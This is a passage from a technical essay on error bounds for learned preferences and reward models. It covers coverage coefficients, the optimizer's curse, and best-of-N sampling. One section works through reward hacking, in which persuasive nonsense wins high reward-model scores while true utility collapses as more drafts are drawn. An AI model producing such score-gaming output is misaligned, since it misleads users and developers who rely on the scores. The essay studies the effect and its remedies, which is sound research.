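Leverage is more useful when people act on the fitted function itself. The heart-transplant study assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the policy's objectives. If that holds, the only errors are in the weights, and K limits the error for policies that no participant saw. If a participant cares about a combination of objectives, such as valuing low mortality only when the system is also fair, the assumption fails and the limit no longer applies.

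### Exactly linear functions

For some functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to get the right answer on every input. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published this method, called self-correction, in 1993. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) presents it for functions of strings of zeros and ones. A linear function g adds up a fixed selection of the digits and returns 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. If strings are added digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, then g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y) for all x and y.

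Suppose f agrees with g on all but a share δ of the inputs, and someone wants to know g(x) for a particular x.

1. Pick a string y at random, with every string equally likely.
2. Look up f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Add the two results.

Both y and x + y are uniformly random, so each lookup is wrong with probability δ, and both are right with probability at least 1 − 2δ. When both are right, the result is g(y) + g(x + y) = g(y) + g(x) + g(y), and the two copies of g(y) cancel, leaving g(x).

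Since these functions take only the values 0 and 1, the squared residual is 1 wherever f is wrong. An RMSE of 0.05 therefore means f is wrong on 0.25 percent of the inputs. Self-correction then gives the right answer with probability at least 99.5 percent for every x, including those where f itself is wrong. Running it three times with a new y each time and taking the majority answer lowers the probability of a wrong answer below 1 in 10,000.

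We can also check that f is close to a linear function without knowing which one, by picking x and y at random and testing whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). O'Donnell shows that if this equation holds with probability at least 1 − δ, f agrees with some linear function on at least a 1 − δ fraction of inputs.

The method requires that the true function is exactly linear, that one can query f at any input, and that y and x + y both follow the distribution under which f is usually right. A utility that is a weighted sum of quantities comes closest to meeting these requirements. If it has no constant term, then u(x) = u(x + y) − u(y), so one could estimate u(x) as f(x + y) − f(y). *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) describes tests of linearity for numerical functions, including earlier tests for programs that return only approximate values. But adding two policies' waiting-list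 deaths can give a number outside the range that P covers. And if the utility is a weighted sum of only a few quantities, it is simpler to estimate the weights directly.

Survey questions don't meet these requirements, because adding a question about gender to a question about foreign students isn't meaningful. Self-correction also produces a new function and leaves the errors in the original approximation. The market alignment condition requires a mixture of the providers' utilities to stay close to the user's, and self-correction would not show this even where it works.

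## Can the guarantee be proved from an average error?

We can change the proof so that it needs only an average error, instead of turning the average error into a worst-case one. The market theorem then holds with an RMSE in place of ε if the evaluation gives enough weight to the outcomes the user reaches. Whether the weight is enough depends on how people and AI providers behave after the evaluation. Researchers in dynamic programming, the mathematics of planning a sequence of decisions, faced the same choice two decades earlier.

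### What the proof uses

In a remark after their theorem on the best-AI selection game, Collina and colleagues point out that the proof applies the market alignment condition only twice, each time to an average:

- Over the outcomes in equilibrium, the approximation must not overvalue the user's utility by more than ε.
- Over the outcomes under the user's ideal rule, which a perfectly aligned provider would adopt, the approximation must not undervalue her utility by more than ε.

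Errors in the opposite directions do no harm.

We can make this exact by redoing the last lines of the proof without ε. As before, E_eq is the average in equilibrium, E_switch is the average after one provider switches to the ideal rule, û is the approximation, and e is its residual. Suppose the user gets less than V* in equilibrium.

1. No provider gains by switching. Weighting the providers' inequalities, adding them up and adding the constant to both sides gives E_switch[û] ≤ E_eq[û].
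2. Since û = u + e, this means E_switch[u] + E_switch[e] ≤ E_eq[u] + E_eq[e].
3. E_switch[u] equals V*, so V* − E_eq[u] ≤ E_eq[e] − E_switch[e].

The user's loss is therefore at most the mean residual in equilibrium minus the mean residual under her ideal rule. If every residual is between −ε and ε, this difference is at most 2ε, which is the original theorem. The proof for a user who talks with all the systems before each decision ends with the same steps, so the new inequality holds in that case too.

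Part of the residual also cancels. The providers influence what the user does but not the state of the world, so the states have the same distribution in both averages. If the approximation overvalues both taking and leaving the umbrella by 0.3 in a storm, the 0.3 appears in both averages and cancels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same idea for reward models in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They subtract from each error the average error over responses to the same prompt, and show that the remaining error alone bounds the loss from acting on the model. The subtraction makes little difference for surveys in which every question has the same number of answers, because the residuals for each question already average zero.

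### From mean residuals to RMSE

The evaluation measures squared residuals under P, while the proof needs mean residuals under two other distributions. Let Q be either of them. If P gives a positive probability to every cell that Q can reach, then

E_Q[e] = Σ Q(a, y) · e(a, y) = Σ P(a, y) · [Q(a, y) / P(a, y)] · e(a, y).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|E_Q[e]| ≤ √C × RMSE, where C = Σ P(a, y) · [Q(a, y) / P(a, y)]².

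C is the coverage coefficient, the average under P of the squared ratio of Q to P. Applying the inequality to both distributions gives

loss ≤ RMSE × (√C_eq + √C_switch).

The coefficient C is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if Q and P are identical. If Q reaches a cell that P never samples, C is infinite and the RMSE gives no guarantee. The table shows the limit for 400 equally weighted cells and an RMSE of 0.05, if both distributions have the same coefficient.

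| Cells that occur in use, all equally often | Coverage coefficient | Limit on the user's loss |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 400 | 2.0 |

In the first row, the RMSE replaces ε. This is slightly pessimistic, because if both distributions matched P exactly, the two mean residuals would be equal and the user would lose nothing. The limit in the last row is twice the worst-case bound derived from the number of cells. In the earlier market with two identical providers, both coefficients are about 200, so the limit is about 2, which is above the actual loss of 0.49.

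The inequality holds for any allowed weights, so a researcher can use whichever weights make the RMSE smallest. Least squares finds these weights, so it suits this version of the theorem better than it suits the original. The RMSE must be the true value under P for one fixed set of weights.

### The providers' influence on the coefficient

A researcher can choose P, but C_eq also depends on the equilibrium, which results from the providers' rules and the user's response to them. Nobody knows the equilibrium before deployment. It is also probably related to the errors, because a provider may profit from steering the user towards actions that the providers value more than she does. A small C_eq is therefore an assumption, as is a small ε.

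Researchers can calculate the equilibria of very small games, as Collina and colleagues did in their simulations. They also found that if the user selects a certain provider in equilibrium, the others can all copy its rule without disturbing the equilibrium or changing her utility, so it is enough to check cases in which every provider uses the same rule. But with 100 questions and four possible recommendations for each, there are still 4¹⁰⁰ such rules, or about 10⁶⁰. Collina and colleagues note that equilibria are computationally hard to find even in simpler settings than theirs.

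Fortunately, we can limit the providers' effect on C without finding the equilibrium. Let π(y) be the probability of state y in use and P(y) its probability in the evaluation. Suppose the evaluation gives equal weight to all A actions in each state. However the providers steer the user,

C ≤ A × C_state, where C_state = Σ π(y)² / P(y).

The coefficient reaches this limit when she always takes the same action in a given state. Her loss is then at most 2 × √(A × C_state) × RMSE. If there are four answers per question, the RMSE is 0.05, and each question comes up as often in use as in the evaluation, her loss is at most 0.20 whatever the providers do. Which questions people will bring to the systems remains uncertain. In the market with two providers, C_state was about 100 because only two of the 200 states came up in the user's decisions.

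This limit is much less helpful when providers must use one rule for many users. With five groups and four possible answers, each question has 1,024 combinations of answers. Even if the evaluation weighted all combinations equally and C_state were 1, an RMSE of 0.05 would give a limit of 2 × √1,024 × 0.05 = 3.2 before multiplying by the transfer factor.

The later market study sampled these combinations according to the groups' answer shares, so unpopular combinations can have far larger coefficients. If an equilibrium led each of the five groups to an answer that only 10 percent of its members chose on a question, the evaluation would sample that combination once in 100,000 draws for that question. If this happened on every question, the coefficient would be at least 100,000 and its square root at least 316.

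### Evidence for a small coefficient

Records of the questions people ask AI systems would help estimate C_state. Suppose an evaluation covers ten topics equally, but half of all real questions concern one topic and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. If use is also even within each topic, C_state is 2.8. With four answers per question and an RMSE of 0.05, the user's loss is at most 0.33. A researcher could lower this limit to 0.20 by matching the evaluation's mix of topics to the records.

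Rare questions matter only if they are much more common in use than in the evaluation. A type of question that makes up 1 percent of use and 0.01 percent of the evaluation adds 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1 to C_state. If its share of use rises to 10 percent, it adds 100, which is enough to make the guarantee useless. Old records may not reveal such a change, for example if people start asking for medical advice only after the systems improve.

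Another approach is to estimate the mean residuals themselves, which avoids the coefficient. If an aligned provider could tell the user the state, the ideal outcome in each state would be her favourite action, and a survey can measure the residual there. The equilibrium outcome is unknown, but its residual can't exceed the largest residual among the actions in that state. It follows that

loss ≤ the average over states of (largest residual in the state − residual at the user's best action).

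The average has to weight each state by how often it occurs in use. Suppose the approximation in the umbrella example is a mixture of several providers' utilities, and all five kinds of weather are equally common. In a storm, the largest residual is 0.40 and the residual for taking the umbrella is 0.02, a difference of 0.38. The difference is zero in the other four kinds of weather, so the average is 0.38 / 5 = 0.076. By comparison, the RMSE of 0.128 and a coverage coefficient of 2 give a limit of 0.36. Doubling the worst-case error gives 0.80, or 0.38 with the best choice of constant.

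This limit treats actions and states differently because the providers can influence only the actions. But it requires accurate utilities for every action, since sampling noise tends to raise the largest of several residuals. For a group of 280 survey respondents and four answers, noise alone would add roughly 0.03.

After deployment, a researcher could also sample real decisions and compare the approximation with the user's utility once the state is known, for example after a doctor learns how a patient fared. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1, a random sample of 400 decisions gives their mean at equilibrium to within about 0.01. This works only if the market is close to equilibrium, and the result may no longer hold when a provider releases a new model. Collina and colleagues list auditing existing markets as an open question.

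### How dynamic programming made the change

In dynamic programming, a decision-maker moves through a series of states and collects rewards. Each action affects the next reward and the next state, and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. A state's value is the expected total discounted reward from following the best plan from there. When there are too many states to list, approximate value iteration starts with a guess at these values and improves it in rounds. Each round computes new estimates for a sample of states, using the rewards and estimated values one step ahead, then fits a function to them.

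The standard guarantee bounded the final loss by 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the worst-case error of these fits. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, observed that such guarantees had limited practical use because most fitting methods minimise a squared error. Munos gave squared-error bounds for policy iteration, a related method that improves a plan directly. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, did the same for value iteration.

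The 2007 theorem uses two distributions over a finite set of states. The fits use μ, which corresponds to P in the market problem, and ν describes the starting states for which we judge the result. Let p be at least 1, and suppose that in every round the fitting error satisfies

( Σ μ(x) · |error(x)|^p )^(1/p) ≤ δ.

Let Lₙ(x) be the value lost by starting in state x and following the plan that looks best according to the approximation after n rounds. Then the upper limits of these losses as n goes to infinity satisfy

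lim sup maxₓ Lₙ(x) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × C(μ)^(1/p) × δ,

lim sup ( Σ ν(x) · Lₙ(x)^p )^(1/p) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × C₂(ν, μ)^(1/p) × δ.

The two coefficients compare where the decision-maker can go with where the fits have data:

- **C(μ)** is the largest possible ratio of the probability of moving to a state y in one step, from any state and with any action, to μ(y).
- **C₂(ν, μ)** equals (1 − γ)² × Σ m · γ^(m−1) · c(m), summed over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here c(m) is the largest possible ratio of the probability of being in a state y after m steps, starting from ν and following any sequence of plans, to μ(y).

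When p = 2, δ bounds the RMSE and the coefficients enter through their square roots, as in the market inequality. The factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² arises because errors carry over from step to step, and it equals 180 when γ = 0.9. The market game has no such factor because it has only one decision.

Munos illustrates the theorem with a line of N states. The decision-maker tries to move left or right, succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise stays put. Both ends are traps that give a reward of 1 per step, and the other states give none. The fits are straight lines, which cannot reproduce the two isolated rewards. With 1,000 states and uniform μ and ν, the RMSE in each round is about 0.045, but even the fit with the smallest worst-case error is off by 0.5 somewhere.

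If γ = 0.5, no state is worth more than 2, so the old guarantee, which limits the loss to 2, is uninformative. C₂ is at most 3.7 however long the line is, so the second inequality limits the root mean square loss to 0.34. C(μ) is 1,000, so the first inequality gives a limit of 5.7, which is worse than the old guarantee. An average error is more useful than a worst-case error only if the coefficient is small enough.

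### Weaker forms of the assumption

Munos's coefficients depend on the largest ratio between two distributions. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replaced this largest ratio with the square root of the average squared ratio, which is √C in the market inequality. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a short proof that the average squared ratio is never larger than the largest ratio.

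Using C instead of the largest ratio can tighten the bound considerably. Suppose the evaluation covers 400 cells equally, while 10 percent of use falls on one cell and the rest is spread evenly over the others. The largest ratio is 40, but C is only 4.8. With an RMSE of 0.05, the mean residual is at most 0.11 using C, compared with 0.32 using the largest ratio.

Farahmand and colleagues show the effect on a line of 1,000 states, with a plan that drifts towards one end. As the plan concentrates there, the largest ratio approaches 1,000, while the root of the average squared ratio approaches √1,000, or about 32. This comparison overstates the gain for an RMSE, because Munos's bound with p = 2 also takes a square root. When the plan uses only one state, the two methods give the same limit.

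Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether such an assumption is necessary. They assume that no plan can make any combination of state and action more than C times as likely as it is in the data, and prove that the amount of data needed to find a good plan is at most proportional to C. They then construct a problem in which C is very large for every data distribution.

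The problem is a tree in which each action leads to a new branch. Only the final branches give rewards, and one of them does so slightly more often than the rest. With four actions and ten steps there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, final branches. No distribution can give substantial weight to all of them, so choosing better data is not always enough. The number of combinations grows the same way in the market with one rule for all users, where n users with four actions each have 4ⁿ combinations.

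Chen and Jiang also describe a more favourable case. A robot might receive an enormous variety of camera images, but its situation depends only on which square of a small grid it occupies. Then some data distribution keeps C down to the number of squares times the number of actions, however many images are possible. With 25 squares and four actions, C is 100.

Requiring the data to cover every plan well can be unnecessarily strict. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between a good action that is common in the data and a bad one that is rare. Finding the good action should be easy, but the rare action makes the coefficient large. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a much weaker assumption, single-policy concentrability, which requires the data to cover only the best plan.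 This can be enough for a learner that avoids actions with little data.

In the market, covering the best plan would limit C_switch but not C_eq, because the providers help determine the equilibrium. The user could get some of the same protection by deciding in advance to consider only actions that the evaluation covered well and to use the systems only for questions it covered well. The theorem would then apply to this smaller set of decisions, and the benchmark V* would be the best result she could get within it.

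## What happens when the learned preferences are used to pick the best option?

Choosing the option with the highest predicted utility tends to select one that the approximation overestimates. The error at the chosen option can therefore be much larger than the RMSE, which measures typical error on options drawn from the evaluation distribution. This situation is common in AI, such as when a language model drafts a hundred answers and a reward model picks one of them.

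### The optimizer's curse

Suppose N options all have the same true utility, and the approximation's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each score is right on average, but the highest score goes to the option with the most flattering error. A normal error exceeds t × σ with probability at most e^(−t²/2), so on average at most N × e^(−t²/2) of the options have an error that large. This number falls to 1 when t = √(2 ln N), so the winner's score is too high by roughly

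σ × √(2 ln N).

The table compares this formula with the exact average for σ = 0.05.

| Options | Average overestimate of the winner | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who take such estimates at face value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, with three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. An option far better than the rest is chosen whatever its error, so its error still averages about zero.

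Disappointment is different from regret, the utility lost by acting on the approximation instead of on the true preferences. If all the options are equally good, an inflated score costs nothing. In general, the chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best one, so

regret ≤ residual at the chosen option − residual at the best option.

The user's loss in the market theorem has the same form. If the errors are unbiased, the second residual averages zero, and the average regret is at most σ × √(2 ln N).

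One remedy is to pull each score towards the average before comparing the options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Suppose true utilities vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an option scores 0.90 with an error of 0.05. The best estimate of its utility is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.05²) = 80 percent of the way from the average to its score, which is 0.84. For a second option that scores 0.92 with an error of 0.1, the best estimate is only halfway, at 0.76, so the first option is the better choice.

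If every option has the same error, this correction lowers the value expected from the chosen option but doesn't change which option is chosen. Changing the choice requires knowing which options have larger errors, and an RMSE averaged over all options doesn't show that.

### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a language model drafts N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. Reward models can have rare but very large errors, which makes the problem worse than in the table above.

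Suppose 99.75 percent of a model's drafts have utilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 0.25 percent are persuasive nonsense with a utility of 0 and a score of 1. The mean squared error is 0.0025, so the RMSE is 0.05. Best-of-N returns nonsense whenever any of the N drafts is nonsense.

| Drafts (N) | Chance of returning nonsense | Average score of the returned answer | Average true utility |
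|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 22% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The score keeps rising as the number of drafts grows, but the true utility peaks at around 20 drafts and then collapses. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization, and a developer who watched only the scores would not notice it.

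The coverage coefficient limits how quickly the average overestimate can grow with N. Let P be the distribution of the model's drafts. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the N drafts, so the probability of returning it is at most N times its probability under P. The coverage coefficient of the returned answers is therefore at most N, and the average overestimate is at most √N × RMSE. With 100 drafts the limit is 0.5, while the actual overestimate in the example is 0.22. With 400 drafts the limit reaches 1 and is uninformative.

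Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a theorem about regret. They compare best-of-N with any better way of answering the prompt, which we can call the target. Let C be the coverage coefficient of the target relative to P, let R be the highest possible reward, and let L = ln(R / RMSE). If N is at least a constant times C × L, then up to a constant factor

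regret ≤ R × C × L / N + √N × RMSE.

The first term is the cost of drafting too few answers to find one as good as the target's. It falls as N grows, while the second term, the cost of the reward model's errors, rises. The best compromise is an N proportional to (R × C × L / RMSE)^(2/3), which gives

regret ≤ (R × C × L × RMSE²)^(1/3),

again up to a constant. To halve this bound, the RMSE has to fall by a factor of about 2.8. Because of the unknown constants, the theorem shows how regret scales but gives no number for a particular reward model.

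Best-of-N cannot do better than this in general. For every N, Huang and colleagues construct a case with a small C in which its regret is proportional to RMSE^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove a limit for all methods that use the same drafts and scores. For any C from 16 up to the largest value that P allows, there are a true reward, a reward model and a target for which

regret ≥ ¼ × √C × RMSE.

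With C = 100 and an RMSE of 0.05, this is 0.125. The gap between the two rates matters most for accurate reward models. If the RMSE is 0.001, then RMSE^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times the RMSE.

The gap nearly disappears if the largest ratio of the target's probabilities to those under P is small, which is a stronger requirement than a small C. The ratio is often small when answers are either right or wrong. If 5 percent of a model's drafts are correct, a target that returns only correct drafts makes each of them 20 times as likely, so the largest ratio and C are both 20. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N then has close to the lowest possible regret.

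### A more cautious way to choose

Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism to reach the lower limit in general. Its setting β controls how strongly it favours high scores.

1. Draft N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(score − λ, 0) / β over these answers equals 1.
3. Give every answer the weight max(score − λ, 0) / β, so answers that score below the threshold get no weight.
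4. Draft new answers one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

With enough drafts, this approximates the distribution that maximises the average score minus a penalty of β × (C − 1) / 2, where C is now the coverage coefficient of the returned answers. A rare answer with a very high score can gain only limited probability, however many drafts the model produces.

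In the example with persuasive nonsense, β = 0.026 puts the threshold at about 0.6. The method then returns nonsense about 4 percent of the time, and the average true utility is 0.71 for any large N. That average is slightly below the 0.72 that best-of-N achieves with 20 drafts, but far above the 0.07 it achieves with 1,000 drafts.

Huang and colleagues prove that if β is proportional to RMSE / √C, the regret is at most a constant times √C × RMSE, which matches their lower bound. The number of drafts required is roughly proportional to √C × R / RMSE. The developer usually knows neither C nor the RMSE for a given prompt, so choosing β still takes some trial and error.

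The experiments tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, generated the answers, and four reward models scored them. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the model's ordinary answers, with N = 8,192 for best-of-N and the best β for the pessimistic method.

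| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

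With the smallest reward model, best-of-N gave worse answers to school mathematics problems than the language model gave when it answered once. As N grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The pessimistic method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other tests. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned β but not N.

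### Ranking errors and squared errors

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model with a large RMSE can still select the best answer every time. Suppose three answers have true utilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The RMSE is 0.59, but the best answer gets the highest score.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures a reward model by its pairwise error, the probability that it disagrees with the true reward about which of two random drafts is better. A tie under only one of the two counts as half a disagreement. A reward model that multiplies every true reward by a positive constant has zero pairwise error, but its squared error can be arbitrarily large if rewards have no upper limit. Developers also train most reward models on comparisons, so pairwise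 error is closer than squared error to what training reduces.

Conversely, when many answers have almost the same true utility, tiny errors are enough to change their order. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which the squared error approaches zero while the pairwise error stays above a fixed level. For example, when half of the answers are nearly tied, that level is 1/16.

They also replace average utility with the win rate, the probability that a method's answer beats an ordinary draft. Write δ for the pairwise error. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N falls short of the target's win rate by at most

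N × δ × ln(1/δ) + E_M, where M = N / ln(1/δ).

E_M adds up, over all answers, the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the answer's probability under P. It measures how much of the target's behaviour is likely to be missing from M drafts. Sriraman and Block prove that no method using the same drafts and scores can do better in general by more than a logarithmic factor. So best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for win rate, but Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal for average utility.

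The two results are compatible. The earlier lower bound relies on a few rare answers with very high rewards. Missing them lowers the average utility a lot but hardly affects the win rate, because a much better answer and a slightly better one each count as one win. For the same reason, a method can have a high win rate and still do serious harm. Suppose ordinary drafts are all worth 0.50, and a method returns an answer worth 0.51 in 95 percent of cases and one worth 0 in the rest. It wins 95 percent of the comparisons, but the average utility falls to about 0.48.

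For right-or-wrong answers, win rate and average utility are equivalent, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. Sriraman and Block add that in the earlier experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N was mostly either more accurate than the pessimistic method or needed fewer drafts.

Reward hacking remains a problem for win rate when N is too large. To fix this, Sriraman and Block suggest drafting N answers, keeping the N/M with the highest scores, and returning one of these at random. M sets how selective the method is, and drafting more answers no longer increases the effect of the reward model's errors. In the nonsense example, picking at random from the top 50 of 1,000 drafts returns nonsense 5 percent of the time and gives an average utility of about 0.74, the best result of the three methods.

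The market alignment condition requires knowing the sizes of the differences between options, which even a perfect ranking leaves out. The user acts under uncertainty, so she has to weigh a gain in one state against a loss in another. Learning from numerical differences between options retains these sizes.

Lee and colleagues show that it can also lead to better choices than minimising the squared error of the utilities themselves. Their example has two contexts (say, mild and severe illness) and two actions (say, treatments A and B).

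| Patients | Share who receive A in the data | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25% | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Severe | 75% | 0.125 | 0 |

Treatment A gives every patient 0.125 more utility than treatment B, but doctors mostly give A to severely ill patients. Suppose there are two candidate approximations, and both ignore severity. The first gives A a utility of 0.125 and B a utility of 0, which gets the difference right but has an RMSE of 0.53. The second gives each treatment its average result in the data, 0.31 for A and 0.56 for B, and has an RMSE of 0.32. Least squares picks the second, which recommends B to every patient and loses 0.125 each time. Fitting the differences between the treatments at the same level of severity picks the first, which correctly recommends A to every patient.

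Neither approach is always better. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary least squares had lower regret when its model was correct and the data contained few comparisons of the actions that mattered. They also trained simple scoring models on a language model's answers to 800 prompts and tested them on 200 others. With 512 scored answers per prompt, fitting differences reduced regret by 10 to 24 percent, depending on which reward model supplied the scores.

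### A lower bound for every learner

So far, the question has been how to use a given reward model. Lee and colleagues prove that even a learner with access to the original data cannot, in general, avoid the factor √C × RMSE.

They consider a learner who has n noisy observations of rewards and a finite set F of candidate functions. Let RMSE be the smallest error that any function in F achieves, and let C limit the coverage coefficients. If n is at least C × log₂|F| and the RMSE is at most R / √(32C), there is a problem in which, whatever the learner does, some true reward makes the average regret at least

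(1/48) × ( √C × RMSE + R × √(C × log₂|F| / n) ).

The second term shrinks as the data grow, but the first does not. The learner may use any method, including one that chooses a function outside F. With probability at least 1/8, the regret is at least half of this bound.

The first term comes from errors on rare actions. For example, suppose C = 10, R = 1 and the RMSE is 0.05. In half of the situations, every function in F treats two actions as equally good, but the rarer action is actually better or worse by 0.22. The data contain too few observations of each situation to determine which. The rarer action makes up 10 percent of the data in these situations and 5 percent overall, so an error of 0.22 on it produces an RMSE of 0.05. A learner who guesses is wrong in half of these situations and loses 0.22 × ¼, or about 0.06, on average. Because the data contain slight evidence about which action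 is better, the proof guarantees a loss of only 0.03.

The number of situations in this construction grows with n. If the situations were fixed, a learner could eventually measure the utility of every action in each of them, and the RMSE of the candidate functions would no longer matter.

The worst-case error in these problems is √(2C) × RMSE, or 0.22 in the example, so the unavoidable regret is proportional to the worst-case error. This example could not arise if a function in F were known to be within 0.05 of the true reward everywhere. Lee and colleagues point to an earlier method, disagreement-based regression, that can avoid the coverage factor when the worst-case error is small. A bound on the worst-case error can therefore support a stronger guarantee than the same bound on the RMSE.

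They also give upper bounds on regret for two ways of using a fitted function. For the usual approach, choosing the action with the highest prediction, the bound is 2 × √(C_all − 1) × RMSE, where C_all is larger when the data rarely include an action that some function in F ranks first. A pessimistic learner subtracts more from its predictions for rarer actions, and its bound is 2 × √(C_best − 1) × RMSE, where C_best depends only on how rare the truly best actions are. If the best action makes up half of the data and another action that some function in F ranks first makes up 1 percent, C_best is 2 and C_all is 100. With an RMSE of 0.05, the bound is 0.10 for the pessimistic learner and about 1.0 for the usual approach. To calculate how much to subtract, the pessimistic learner has to know the RMSE and how often the data include each action.

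### Learning to choose without a given reward model

The theorems about best-of-N assume that the reward model's error is known. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study when labelled answers are enough for a learner to choose reliably. They assume that every answer is either good or bad, and that the language model produces a good one with probability at least γ for almost every prompt. The learner sees prompts with several answers each, labelled good or bad, and then has to pick a good answer for a new prompt.

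They find that this is possible exactly when a number they call the alignment dimension is finite. This number is the length of the longest list of answer pairs that passes a test. Each pair responds to some prompt, and the list passes if, whichever answer in each pair is named the winner, some possible reward function makes all the winners good and all the losers bad. If lists of any length pass, knowing the winners of some pairs may reveal nothing about the others.

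Learning which answers are good can be much harder than learning to choose one. Suppose each prompt has a numbered list of answers, and every answer up to a hidden cutoff is good. The language model drafts only the last good answer and the first bad one, with equal probability. The cutoff for a new prompt is unpredictable, so when the list is long, choosing with any good-or-bad labelling learned in advance is hardly better than chance. But choosing the lower-numbered draft always works and takes no training. Hanneke and colleagues note that a numerical reward model might also succeed, since its scores can encode a ranking.

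The general method is a tournament. The learner trains a comparator on pairs with one good and one bad answer, uses it to compare every pair of drafts for the new prompt, and returns the draft with the most wins. If the comparator is right about every mixed pair, each good draft beats all the bad ones, while a bad draft can beat only other bad ones, so a good draft always wins the tournament.

This guarantee requires an extremely accurate comparator. If γ is 0.2 and the learner should fail at most 5 percent of the time, 19 drafts are enough, which form 171 pairs. The proof allows a 2.5 percent chance that any of these comparisons is wrong, so the comparator's error on a random pair can be at most 0.025/171, or about 1 in 7,000. This condition is sufficient, and a tournament may often succeed with a weaker comparator.

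### Valuations that can be learned but not optimised

Economists have studied a similar problem with valuations, which give a buyer's utility for every bundle of goods. *Learning Submodular Functions* (Balcan and Harvey, 2011) examines valuations with diminishing returns, where an item adds less to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. Its method uses a moderate number of sampled bundles to learn a function that is within a certain factor of the true value on most bundles from the same distribution. In general, this factor is roughly the square root of the number of goods, but it can be a constant if each good enters the sampled bundles independently and no single good is worth too much.

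A function that is accurate on most bundles may be of little use for finding the best one. Suppose a library has 1,000 books, 100 on each of ten topics, and a reader values a collection by the share of topics it covers. A researcher samples collections by including each book with probability one half. Nearly every such collection covers all ten topics, so a function that always predicts 1 is almost never wrong. If the reader then wants the best ten books, one on each topic would give her a utility of 1, but the samples don't show which book covers which topic. Ten random books would give her about 0.65.

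In this example, sampling pairs of books would solve the problem, because two books on the same topic are worth less together than two on different topics. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2017), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, prove that better sampling is not always enough. They study valuations that, like the reader's, depend on how much a bundle covers. An algorithm can learn such valuations accurately on most bundles, and if the valuation is fully known, a simple procedure finds a bundle of a given size worth at least 63 percent of the best of that size. But for some of these valuations, no distribution of samples lets an algorithm guarantee any fixed percentage of the best value unless the number of samples grows faster than every polynomial in the number of goods.

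If the valuation is a weighted sum, this difficulty disappears. Enough varied bundles determine the weight of every item, and the best bundle of ten is the ten items with the highest weights. The heart-transplant study relied on the same kind of assumption.

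## How closely can the worst-case error be measured or bounded directly?

A laptop can compute a survey's worst-case error over all the questions the researchers asked, although Collina and colleagues used RMSE in their later study because they considered exact worst-case errors prohibitive to compute. The main obstacles are sampling noise and questions that nobody has asked. Researchers can bound the share of unasked questions with large errors or search for bad cases, but neither method gives the maximum error over all unasked questions.

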